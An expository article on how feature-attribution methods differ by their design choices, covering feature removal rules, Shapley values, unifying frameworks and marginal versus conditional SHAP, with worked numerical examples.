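# Comparing feature-attribution methods by their design choices

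## Feature attribution and the removal of features

Feature-attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output by giving each input feature a number that measures how much that feature contributed. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods, and two of them often score the same prediction differently even when both work as designed. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace much of this disagreement to mathematical choices that users rarely see, such as what it means for a feature to be absent and which input to compare against.

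Here, a trained model is a fixed function $f$ that takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ made of $d$ features and returns an output $f(x)$, such as the probability that a patient has a disease. A feature can be the patient's age, a pixel in an image or a token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) separates feature attribution from data attribution, which scores the examples a model learned from, and from component attribution, which scores parts inside the model such as single neurons.

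### One prediction or a whole dataset

Feature attribution is easiest for linear models. Suppose a model predicts the monthly rent of a flat as 200, plus 10 for every square metre, plus 50 for a balcony. A flat of 60 square metres with a balcony is predicted to rent for 850. The coefficient 10 describes how the model treats floor area in general, and the product 10 × 60 = 600 is what floor area contributed to this one prediction. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, use the same two quantities to introduce the difference between a global and a local attribution. They warn that multiplying the coefficient by the value implicitly compares the input with a value of zero, which in this example means a flat of zero square metres. Compared with a flat of 50 square metres, floor area contributes only 10 × (60 − 50) = 100.

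A local explanation concerns a single prediction, such as one patient's diagnosis, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over an entire dataset. The two can differ, since a rare blood value may determine the diagnosis of the one patient who has it but barely affect the model's accuracy over ten thousand patients.

According to *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025), attributions for linear models have a canonical definition. Each feature has its own term, so its contribution is determined once a point of comparison is chosen. Tree ensembles (large collections of decision trees) and deep neural networks do not have a separate term for each feature. They pass the features through so many operations that nobody can tell a feature's role from the parameters, and a feature's effect may depend on the values of the others.

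### What "missing" has to mean

Some feature-attribution methods remove a feature and observe what changes, without examining the inside of the model. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 published methods that work this way. It connects the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two situations that are alike in every respect but one.

Removing a feature is difficult because the function $f$ takes $d$ inputs, and most models need a value for every one. A neural network's first layer multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, which it cannot do if an input is missing. A decision tree that splits patients at age 60 usually has no branch for "age unknown". Replacing the missing value with zero lets the model run, but zero is itself a value. An age of zero means a newborn, and a pixel value of zero means black.

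Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe an image classifier that correctly labels a brain scan "tumor". When they black out patches of the scan that have nothing to do with the tumor, the label flips to "healthy", although the tumor is still in plain view. Across many scans, the errors skew towards "healthy", a distortion known as missingness bias. A method that scores patches by such changes would attribute much of the diagnosis to irrelevant background. The change in output comes from the strangeness of a half-black scan and has little to do with lost evidence.

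A few models do accept inputs with missing values. TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets, has built-in handling for them. In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) use this to explain another model. They give TabPFN that model's outputs, mark some features as missing, and have TabPFN predict the output from the rest. The result depends on how TabPFN handles missing values, so this method still involves a choice about how to remove features.

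Every method of this kind therefore needs a feature removal rule, which is a way to get an output while treating some features as unknown. Covert and colleagues describe the rule as a new function $F(x_S)$ that accepts any subset of the features, where $S$ is the set of features that stay and $x_S$ is their values. $F$ should return the same output as $f$ when $S$ contains every feature, and its output should not depend on the values of the features outside $S$. Even blurring part of a photograph fails the second condition, because a blurred mountain is still recognisable.

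Many rules meet both conditions, and they give different outputs. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026), which applies attribution to models that track what students have learned, states that there is no single correct way for a model to handle the features left out.

### The game

A removal rule makes it possible to evaluate the model on every subset of features. The tools for analyzing the results come from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group might divide what its members earn together. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company whose daily profit depends on which employees turn up. The problem is how the company should divide the full profit among its employees, given the profit for every possible group of them.

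In feature attribution, the features take the place of the employees. Let $D = \{1, \dots, d\}$ be the set of all features. The game is a function $v$ that gives a number to every subset $S$ of $D$, including the empty set $\varnothing$. The number $v(S)$ measures the model's behaviour when only the features in $S$ are available. To explain a single prediction, one usually uses the model's output, $v(S) = F(x_S)$. Other games use the model's error on one example or over a whole dataset.

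Chen and colleagues stress that someone has to build a game from a machine-learning model, because the model is not itself a game. Two people can build different games from the same model.

A game holds a great many numbers. Three features have 8 subsets, and twenty have 1,048,576. Nobody can take in a million values, so an attribution method needs a way of condensing them to one score per feature. The usual building block is the marginal contribution of feature $i$ to a subset $S$ that does not contain it:

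$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$$

The marginal contribution of feature $i$ is the change in the game's value when $i$ joins a subset of the other features. It depends on which features are already there, just as an employee's key helps open a shop only if nobody who arrived earlier has one. A feature therefore has one marginal contribution for each subset it could join.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, is the most widely used way to condense a feature's marginal contributions into one number. Features are added one at a time, and each feature's marginal contribution is measured when it is added. A feature's Shapley value is the average of these contributions over all $d!$ possible orders.

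Many orders repeat the same calculation, because what a feature adds depends only on which features came before it and not on how they were arranged. Grouping the repeats gives the standard formula:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The bracket is the marginal contribution, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. There are $d!$ orders of all the features. The members of $S$ can be ordered in $|S|!$ ways before $i$, and the remaining features can be ordered in $(d-|S|-1)!$ ways after it.

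Shapley values have a summing property on which much of their appeal rests. They add up to the value with all features minus the value with none:

$$\sum_{i \in D} \phi_i(v) = v(D) - v(\varnothing)$$

In any single order, the first feature contributes its own value minus $v(\varnothing)$, the second contributes the value of the first two minus the value of the first, and so on. When these contributions are added, each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the intermediate values cancel and leave $v(D) - v(\varnothing)$. Every order gives this total, so the average over orders does too.

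Shapley proved that only one scoring rule satisfies this property together with three others: two features that contribute equally to every subset get equal scores, a feature that never changes the value gets zero, and if one game is a weighted sum of several others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. The proof starts from a given game, so it doesn't determine which removal rule or measured behaviour should define that game.

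### A model that needs any one of three features

A tiny model shows all of this at work. It has three features, each either on (1) or off (0). The output is 1 if any of them is on and 0 otherwise. In the input to explain, all three are on, and the removal rule sets a removed feature to off. The game then has these eight values:

| Features kept | Input to the model | Value |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
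| {1} | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| {2} | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| {3} | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| {1, 2} | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| {1, 3} | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| {2, 3} | (0, 1, 1) | 1 |
| {1, 2, 3} | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |

Three features can arrive in six orders. Take the order 1, 2, 3. Feature 1 arrives first and lifts the value from 0 to 1, a contribution of 1. Feature 2 finds the value already at 1 and contributes 0, and so does feature 3. The other five orders go the same way, with all the credit falling to whichever feature comes first:

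| Order of arrival | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Average** | **1/3** | **1/3** | **1/3** |

The formula gives the same result. Feature 1's only nonzero marginal contribution is to the empty set. Its weight is 0! × 2! / 3! = 2/6, which gives a score of 1/3. The three scores add up to 1, which is the value with all features (1) minus the value with none (0).

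Switching feature 1 off leaves the output at 1, so the score of 1/3 is not a prediction of how much the output would fall. Other summaries of the same eight values give other scores.

### Why there is no answer key

Disputes between attribution methods can remain even when the model is simple enough to understand completely. The any-of-three model takes one line of code, which fixes the output for each of the eight possible inputs. That line contains neither the value 1/3 nor any rule for splitting the credit for an effect that the features produce jointly or could each have produced alone.

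Sarpong and Commey illustrate the point with a model that multiplies two features, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, at the input (1, 1). If removed features are set to zero, the model outputs 0 when only one feature is kept and 1 when both are. The Shapley value gives each feature one half, which seems fair, but nothing in the multiplication itself determines that split. In their view, the question of which method is correct is usually ill-posed because it amounts to asking which formal properties one prefers. A program can still miscompute the quantity it is meant to compute, and the size of that error is well defined once the quantity is.

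Benchmarks that claim to provide a ground truth have had to make the same choices. For *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small neural networks by hand so that they would know exactly how each one works, then specified the attributions a good method should return. For a weighted sum, they set one feature to zero and record the change in output, a choice that is hard to dispute. For models that compute a logical AND or OR, they instead divide the change in output evenly among the features that would have to flip. They offer no ground truth for Boolean formulas in general, citing the difficulty of defining a reference input.

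Lee and colleagues' networks with conflicting features show how much the scores can depend on such a rule. Suppose one feature adds 1 to the output, a second feature cancels it, and both are present, so the output is 0. Lee and colleagues remove the canceller first. The output rises to 1, so the canceller scores −1. They then remove the other feature, and the output falls back to 0, so that feature scores +1. In the opposite order, neither removal would change the output, and both scores would be 0. The Shapley value averages the two orders, giving +1/2 and −1/2. A correct, exact Shapley calculation would therefore be marked partly wrong against this answer key.

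In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) note that "ground truth" can mean either the features that determine the label in the world or the features that influence the model, even if the model has learned something spurious. They pursue the second. They start from an existing set of computer-generated bird pictures, in which one can delete a wing or a beak cleanly and show the background behind it. The training data include birds with missing parts, so an incomplete bird is not unusual for the model. This deals well with the problem that Sridhar and colleagues found in brain scans.

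It leaves unresolved how to split credit among features. They define the true importance of a part as the output for the whole input minus the output without that part. This rule would give all three features of the any-of-three model a score of zero. For tables, they lower a feature by one of a hundred steps instead of removing it. A method that correctly measures the effect of removing a feature could then score badly, because it is compared against the effect of a small decrease.

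## The choices that define a method

Covert and colleagues describe each of the 26 methods they study by three choices: how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it measures, and how it summarises the measurements. Most of the methods first appeared as complete algorithms, each with its own name and motivation, which makes it hard to see what they have in common. Comparing them by these three choices shows that many differ in only one.

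### From a model to a score

The removal rule is a function that takes an input and a subset of the features:

$$F : \mathcal{X} \times \mathcal{P}(D) \to \mathcal{Y}$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of possible inputs, $\mathcal{P}(D)$ the set of all subsets of the features, and $\mathcal{Y}$ the set of possible outputs. Covert and colleagues found 14 such rules in use. The simplest replace the removed features with fixed values, such as zeros or grey pixels. Marginal removal averages the output over replacement values drawn from the data without regard to the features that stay. Conditional removal averages over values that are likely given the features that stay. Other rules require training either a separate model for every subset or a single surrogate model to reproduce the original model's outputs from only some of the features.

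The model behaviour turns $F$ into a game, $v : \mathcal{P}(D) \to \mathbb{R}$. For a single input, the game can be the prediction itself or the negative error, $v(S) = -\ell(F(x_S), y)$, where $\ell$ measures how far a prediction is from the true answer $y$. The minus sign gives positive scores to features that reduce the error. Averaging over a dataset gives a game for a global explanation. Some methods replace $y$ with the model's full output $f(x)$, so they identify features that reproduce that output, whether or not it is correct.

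The summary technique is a map from games to explanations. In feature attribution, it returns one score per feature, $E : \mathcal{U} \to \mathbb{R}^d$, where $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of all games on $d$ features. In feature selection, it returns a subset of the full feature set $D$, $E : \mathcal{U} \to \mathcal{P}(D)$. The Shapley value is one of eight techniques on the list. Another is the loss in value from removing a single feature $i$ from $D$, $v(D) - v(D \setminus \{i\})$, and a third selects the $k$ features with the highest value together.

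The earlier rent model (200, plus 10 per square metre, plus 50 for a balcony) is simple enough to follow through all three steps. Suppose the flat has 60 square metres and a balcony, and its actual rent is 800. Removed features take default values of 50 square metres and no balcony. Measuring the prediction gives one game, and measuring the error gives another:

| Features known | Game 1: predicted rent | Game 2: minus the absolute error |
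|---|---|---|
| none | 700 | −100 |
| floor area | 800 | 0 |
| balcony | 750 | −50 |
| both | 850 | −50 |

Two summaries of each game produce four sets of scores:

| Behaviour | Summary | Floor area | Balcony |
|---|---|---|---|
| prediction | remove one feature | 100 | 50 |
| prediction | Shapley value | 100 | 50 |
| error | remove one feature | 0 | −50 |
| error | Shapley value | 50 | 0 |

With floor area alone, the prediction is the correct value, 800. Adding the balcony makes it 50 too high, so removing one feature at a time gives the balcony −50. Floor area gets 0 because the prediction is equally far off without it, 50 too low instead of 50 too high. The Shapley value also counts the effect of each feature when it is added first, so floor area gets 50 and the balcony gets 0.

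### Thirteen methods and their neighbours

The table below gives the choices behind thirteen of the methods, following Covert and colleagues. Occlusion and RISE come from work on image classifiers. LIME fits a simple additive model to the outputs for many altered copies of an input. SHAP brought the Shapley value into wide use for explaining predictions, and KernelSHAP is a practical version of SHAP. SAGE, Shapley Net Effects and SPVIM are global methods that score features by how much they contribute to a model's accuracy. L2X and REAL-X each train a selector, a model that picks which features to show for each input.

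| Method | Feature removal | Model behaviour | Summary technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | zeros | prediction | remove one feature |
| CXPlain | zeros | error on one example | remove one feature |
| PredDiff | conditional | prediction | remove one feature |
| RISE | zeros | prediction | mean value of subsets that contain the feature |
| LIME (images) | default values | prediction | coefficients of an additive model |
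| SHAP | conditional or marginal | prediction | Shapley value |
| KernelSHAP | marginal | prediction | Shapley value |
| LossSHAP | conditional | error on one example | Shapley value |
| SAGE | conditional | error over a dataset | Shapley value |
| Shapley Net Effects | separate linear models | error over a dataset | Shapley value |
| SPVIM | separate models | error over a dataset | Shapley value |
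| L2X | surrogate model | distance from the full output | high-value subset |
| REAL-X | surrogate model | distance from the full output | high-value subset |

Covert and colleagues also list 16 groups of closely related methods. In 14 of these groups, the methods share two of the three choices and differ in the third. Occlusion, for example, differs from each of three other methods in one choice. PredDiff uses conditional removal instead of zeros, CXPlain uses the error instead of the prediction, and RISE uses a different summary. When two methods that differ in only one choice give different exact scores for the same model and input, that choice must be the cause.

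Some of the matches in the list are only approximate. Occlusion, RISE and LIME for images share a removal rule only if LIME's default value is zero. PredDiff and SHAP both measure the prediction $p$, but PredDiff measures it in log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, while a SHAP user may well explain the probability itself.

The scale can change which feature ranks higher. Suppose a model with three features outputs a probability of 0.60 when it knows only feature 1, 0.50 when it knows only feature 2, 0.94 when it knows features 1 and 3, and 0.99 when it knows features 2 and 3. In a game with three players, the Shapley value of feature 1 minus that of feature 2 is

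$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{1,3\}) - v(\{2,3\})\bigr]$$

With probabilities this comes to +0.025, so feature 1 ranks higher. With log-odds it comes to about −0.72, and feature 2 ranks higher.

### The pairs that share all three choices

In two of the 16 groups, the methods do not differ in any of the three choices, and Covert and colleagues explain each group in a footnote. One group consists of L2X and REAL-X. They give different explanations because L2X trains its surrogate model together with the selector, whereas REAL-X first trains the surrogate on randomly drawn subsets. A smaller difference is in how many features they select, which the label "high-value subset" does not specify. L2X always picks exactly $k$ features, and REAL-X picks as many as are worth a fixed penalty per feature.

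The other group consists of Shapley Net Effects and SPVIM. Both compare models trained on different subsets of the features, measure the error over a dataset and summarize the results with Shapley values. Shapley Net Effects was designed for linear models and becomes impractical with many features or more complex models. SPVIM extends the approach to any kind of model by estimating the Shapley values from a sample of the subsets. For the same kind of model, both methods estimate the same values.

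More computing power would reduce only one of these differences. SPVIM's estimates approach the exact values as it samples more subsets, but L2X and REAL-X can still give different results however long they run, because they train their surrogates for different goals. The three choices define a method's target, but training and estimation also affect which numbers or features the user gets.

### Are the choices independent?

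Covert and colleagues call the three choices independent, meaning that any combination is possible. Their lists of 14 removal rules, six behaviours and eight summaries allow 672 combinations, and they tried more than 60 new ones. The claim is mathematically sound, because a behaviour can use the output of any removal rule and a summary can use any game. But some rules need a particular kind of data or model. Blurring makes sense for images, and one TreeSHAP rule works only on decision trees.

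Two of the 14 rules do not fully remove features. One is blurring, which leaves large shapes recognisable. The other is LIME's sampling for tabular data. When it removes a feature with a few possible values, it draws a replacement from the feature's other values, so a feature that is either on or off always flips.

For a model that outputs 1 when any of three features is on, LIME's rule can give different outputs for different inputs even after all three features are removed. Removing them from (1, 1, 1) gives (0, 0, 0) and an output of 0, while removing them from (0, 0, 0) gives (1, 1, 1) and an output of 1. These outputs ought to be the same because every feature is hidden in both cases. Each input still defines a game, and every summary can still be applied to it, but $v(\varnothing)$ is no longer the model's output without any information about the input.

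L2X poses a different problem. It trains its surrogate model, which is part of the removal rule, together with its selector, which is part of the summary technique. Replacing the selector may therefore also change the surrogate.

Even when the choices combine freely, the effect of one can depend on the others. In the rent example, switching from removing one feature to the Shapley value left both scores unchanged for the prediction but moved them by 50 for the error. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, found a similar dependence between removal and summary. They fitted a model to data whose target was $2(x_1 + x_2 + x_3) + x_1x_2(1 + x_3)$ plus a little noise, with a fourth feature that was not in the formula. When the features were uncorrelated, the removal rule made no difference. When every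 pair had a correlation of 0.9, conditional removal gave all four features, including the unused one, equally high scores if each was added on its own. It gave them small scores if each was removed from the full set, because the other three carried nearly the same information.

A problem caused by one choice can sometimes be fixed by changing another. For example, conditional removal spreads credit among correlated features, and Covert and colleagues point to a variant of the Shapley value that can concentrate it on fewer of them.

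### Schemes that add estimation or gradients

Chen and colleagues, including the three researchers who proposed the removal framework, later sorted 24 algorithms by two factors: the removal rule and the estimation strategy. They fixed the other choices by considering only Shapley values and focusing on single predictions. Their scheme separates algorithms that compute or approximate the same values in different ways. Some strategies work for any model but use random sampling, so their results vary from run to run. Others are much faster because they exploit the structure of linear models, trees or neural networks, but each relies on assumptions about that structure. The scheme does not cover Occlusion, RISE or the selectors.

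Gradient methods fall outside both schemes. A gradient measures how quickly the output changes as a feature changes slightly, so nothing is removed. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, bring eight methods together, four of them gradient methods, by treating each as the fitting of a simple model $g$ to the original model $f$ near the input $x_0$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}} \; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

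Here $\mathcal{G}$ is a class of simple models, in practice linear ones. The random change $\xi$ produces altered copies of the input, and its distribution $\mathcal{Z}$ defines the neighbourhood. The loss $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ on those copies. The eight methods differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss.

LIME, KernelSHAP and Occlusion switch features off in different patterns and compare the outputs of $f$ and $g$. The gradient methods compare their slopes. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input, and its result approaches the plain gradient as the noise shrinks to zero. Integrated Gradients, in the form used here, scales the whole input by random factors between 0 and 1. As the factors all approach 1, its result approaches the gradient times the input. For $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 3$, the plain gradient is 6, Integrated Gradients gives 9, and the gradient times the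 input is 18.

Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well an explanation fits $f$ in one neighbourhood, there is another in which its worst error is at least as large as the distance between $f$ and the class of simple models. That distance is zero only if $f$ belongs to the class. Anyone looking for the best explanation therefore has to choose a neighbourhood first.

The scheme covers only local explanations, and it makes the removal rule less visible. Under the scheme, KernelSHAP multiplies a removed feature by zero, whereas Covert and colleagues list it under marginal removal. The scheme also excludes some well-known methods for neural networks, including DeepLIFT, which passes contributions backwards through the layers, and Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that matter to one of the later layers.

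Sarpong and Commey include these network methods by using five choices:

- the value function, which defines what it means for a feature to be absent;
- the reference input for the comparison;
- the path from that reference to the input;
- the distribution of altered inputs that counts as local;
- the conservation rule, which specifies what quantity is passed back through a network.

The drawback of this wider coverage is that most methods involve only some of the five choices. The choice of path applies to Integrated Gradients but not to Occlusion, and the choice of conservation rule applies to DeepLIFT but not to LIME. Two methods from different families therefore cannot be neighbours, meaning methods that differ in only one choice. The choices also overlap, since a fixed reference input already determines one of the possible value functions. There is no separate choice of summary technique,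 and global methods such as SAGE are out of scope.

### Schemes built from simpler pieces

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, begin with the simplest model they can find: one that outputs 1 inside a rectangular box of inputs and 0 everywhere else. They decide what score each feature should get for such a model. Since sums of weighted boxes can approximate any continuous model, adding up the scores for the boxes gives scores for the model. The result is an integral,

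$$\phi_j(x, f) = \int f(y) \, d\mu_{j,x}(y)$$

where $\mu_{j,x}$ assigns weights to the possible inputs. In this scheme, choosing a method means choosing these weights for every feature.

The paper's introductory example has two features, each between 0 and 1. A feature's score is the average output when that feature keeps its value and the other varies evenly over its range. For the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, feature 2 scores 1/2, even though it does not affect the output. The scheme permits this because it does not require unused features to score zero. It also allows negative weights, so one could subtract the average output over all inputs to bring the score to zero. The scheme makes such decisions explicit but gives little guidance on how to make them, and the paper uses it to recover only a handful of existing methods.

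*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) keeps the behaviour and summary choices but expresses the removal rule as a way of writing $f$ as a sum, with one term for each subset of the features. For example, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ has an output of 1 at the input (1, 1). If removed features are set to 0, the whole output belongs to the joint term for both features. If they are set to 0.5, the constant term, the two single-feature terms and the joint term each contribute 0.25. The default value therefore also determines how much of the output counts as a joint effect.

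The summary technique in this scheme is a set of fixed weights for adding up the values of the game. This stricter form lets Gevaert and Saeys prove conditions under which a method is guaranteed to behave in certain ways. The scheme also covers interaction scores, which measure the joint effect of features beyond their separate effects. It does not cover feature selection, so it excludes L2X and REAL-X.

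Fumagalli and colleagues use a similar decomposition but turn the choice of method into four questions for a practitioner:

1. Is the explanation about one prediction or about the model in general?
2. Should it score single features, groups of features, or the interactions within groups?
3. Should a fixed baseline, marginal removal or conditional removal stand in for missing features?
4. Should a feature's score include none of its interactions with other features, a share of them, or all of them?

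For the fourth question, the summary techniques for single features reduce to three. A "pure" effect measures the result of adding the feature to the empty set, a "full" effect measures the result of removing it from the complete set, and the Shapley value is a "partial" effect that lies between them. For the model $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), with removed features set to zero, feature 1 has a pure effect of 1 and a full effect of 3. Its Shapley value is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83, because the Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the features involved.

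The same distinction appeared when Fumagalli and colleagues explained a language model's rating of the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". By itself, the word "but" lowered the rating. Its Shapley value and full effect were both positive, because its interactions with "bad" and "enjoyable" raised the rating. The three summaries do not include RISE's average. Fumagalli and colleagues also acknowledge that their scheme does not fully cover LIME and does not address estimation methods.

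These gaps affect what counts as a disagreement. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) build on the four questions in *GRANITE*. They define a disagreement as a difference between two explanations of the same behaviour that is caused by the removal rule or the treatment of interactions. They illustrate both causes with the model $3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4$. Feature 2 is equally likely to be −1 or 1, so the pure effect of feature 1 averages to zero under marginal removal. The full effect of feature 1 is $3x_1x_2$, which is 3 when $x_1 = x_2 = 1$.

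Feature 4 does not interact with any other feature, but its values tend to follow those of feature 3. With marginal removal, its pure effect is $2x_4$. Conditional removal adds the expected value of feature 3 given feature 4, which in this set-up raises the score at $x_4 = 1$ from 2 to about 2.76. A gap caused by training a surrogate model or sampling too few subsets would not count as disagreement under this definition, although a user would still see two different explanations.

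## Two ways to fill in a removed feature: marginal and conditional SHAP

SHAP has two versions, marginal and conditional, which differ only in the values that replace removed features. A feature can appear to matter in one version and not at all in the other, and researchers have argued since at least 2019 about which version is right.

### The two formulas

Let $x$ be the input to explain, $X$ a random input from the data, and $\bar{S}$ the set of features outside $S$. Marginal SHAP is the Shapley value of the game

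$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})\bigr]$$

and conditional SHAP is the Shapley value of the game

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}}) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

Marginal SHAP copies the known values $x_S$ into every row of a data table and averages the model's outputs over the altered rows. Conditional SHAP averages the outputs over only the rows that already contain $x_S$. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the example of a model that uses a person's age and whether they hold a driving licence. To remove the licence feature for a 12-year-old, marginal SHAP runs the model on 12-year-olds with licences, and conditional SHAP does not. Some papers call marginal SHAP "interventional" or "off-manifold", and conditional SHAP "observational" or "on-manifold".

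When the features are independent, the distribution of $X_{\bar{S}}$ given $X_S = x_S$ is the same as its distribution over the whole dataset. Both games therefore have the same value for every subset, so the two versions of SHAP give the same attributions.

Even when features are dependent, both games start at the model's average output $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, when no feature is known, and end at $f(x)$, when all are known. By the summing property, both sets of scores add up to $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$. The choice between the two rules affects only how that total is divided among the features.

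### Two features that usually match

Suppose a model takes two features, returns the first and ignores the second, so $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two match 90% of the time. The input to explain is (1, 1).

| Features known | Marginal game | Conditional game |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {1} | 1 | 1 |
| {2} | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 1 |

The games differ only when feature 2 is the only known feature. Marginal removal draws feature 1 without regard to feature 2, so feature 1 is 1 half the time. Conditional removal draws feature 1 from the cases where feature 2 is 1, and feature 1 is also 1 in 90% of those cases.

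With two features, a Shapley value is the average of two marginal contributions, one for joining first and one for joining second. Marginal SHAP gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.5) = 0.5, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0$$

and conditional SHAP gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.9) = 0.3, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0.2.$$

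If the features match with probability $m$, conditional SHAP gives feature 2 a score of $(m - 0.5)/2$. The score rises from 0 when the features are independent to 0.25 when they always match. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses the case of a perfect match, in which the ignored feature gets half of all the credit.

### Linear models

For a linear model $f(x) = b + \sum_i \beta_i x_i$, marginal SHAP has a short formula:

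$$\phi_i = \beta_i (x_i - \mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average of feature $i$ in the data. When feature $i$ joins a subset, its term changes from $\beta_i \mu_i$ to $\beta_i x_i$ and the other terms stay the same. Every marginal contribution therefore equals $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, as does their average, so a feature with a coefficient of zero always scores zero.

Conditional SHAP is harder to compute because a known feature also shifts the expected values of the others. Rozenfeld works out the case of two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$:

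$$\phi_1 = \beta_1 x_1 + \frac{\rho}{2}\bigl(\beta_2 x_1 - \beta_1 x_2\bigr)$$

The first term is the marginal score, and the second moves credit from one feature to the other. If $\beta_1 = 0$, feature 1 still scores $\rho \beta_2 x_1 / 2$. The matching features fit this formula if we recode their values from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1. Their correlation is 0.8, and the recoded model's coefficient for the feature it uses is 0.5, so the ignored feature scores 0.8 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.2, as before.

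### Drawing each feature separately

Two other methods, QII (Quantitative Input Influence) and the 2010 version of IME (Interactions Method for Explanation), also explain a prediction with Shapley values and differ from SHAP only in the distribution they draw from. QII draws each removed feature separately from its own distribution in the data, a rule that Covert and colleagues call the product of marginals. IME draws each one uniformly from its range of possible values:

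$$F_{\text{QII}}(x_S) = \mathbb{E}_{\prod_i p(X_i)}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})\bigr], \qquad F_{\text{IME}}(x_S) = \mathbb{E}_{\prod_i u_i(X_i)}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})\bigr]$$

where $p(X_i)$ is the distribution of feature $i$ in the data and $u_i$ is the uniform one.

Marginal removal breaks the link between known and removed features, but it preserves the links among the removed features because it takes them all from the same row. QII breaks those links too. If a model outputs 1 when the two features from the example match and 0 when they don't, removing both features gives 0.9 under marginal removal, the actual rate of matches, and 0.5 under QII. At the input (1, 1) the output is 1, so each feature scores 0.05 under marginal removal (half of 1 − 0.9) and 0.25 under QII (half of 1 − 0.5).

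Uniform removal also ignores how common each value is. Suppose a model outputs 1 for the 1% of people who have a certain feature and 0 for everyone else. For a person who has it, the feature's attribution is 0.99 under marginal removal and 0.5 under uniform removal.

### Credit for features the model ignores

Janzing and colleagues regard any credit for an ignored feature as a mistake. Their argument treats the inputs of a program as causes of its output, whatever causes what in the world outside. To find the effect of some inputs, one sets them by hand and lets the rest vary as they normally do. Causal inference writes such an intervention as $do(X_S = x_S)$, and here it leads to the marginal game:

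$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})\bigr]$$

Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined it with conditional removal and used marginal removal as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was the right quantity to compute, and that efforts to bring it closer to the conditional one made it worse.

In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) turn the same intuition into an axiom called Dummy, which requires a feature that never affects the model's output to score zero. Shapley's theorem contains a similar condition, but it applies to the game rather than to the model. In the conditional game above, feature 2, which the model ignores, raises the value from 0.5 to 0.9, so its score of 0.2 breaks Dummy without contradicting the theorem. Sundararajan and Najmi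 also trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional SHAP also gave nonzero scores to the other seven.

They found another problem when they estimated the conditional averages directly from the data. With continuous measurements, the only row that matches an input on any feature may be the input itself. The first feature added then gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every feature the same score, regardless of the model. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to cause this. Including nearby rows avoids this problem, but the scores then depend on how near a row has to be to be included.

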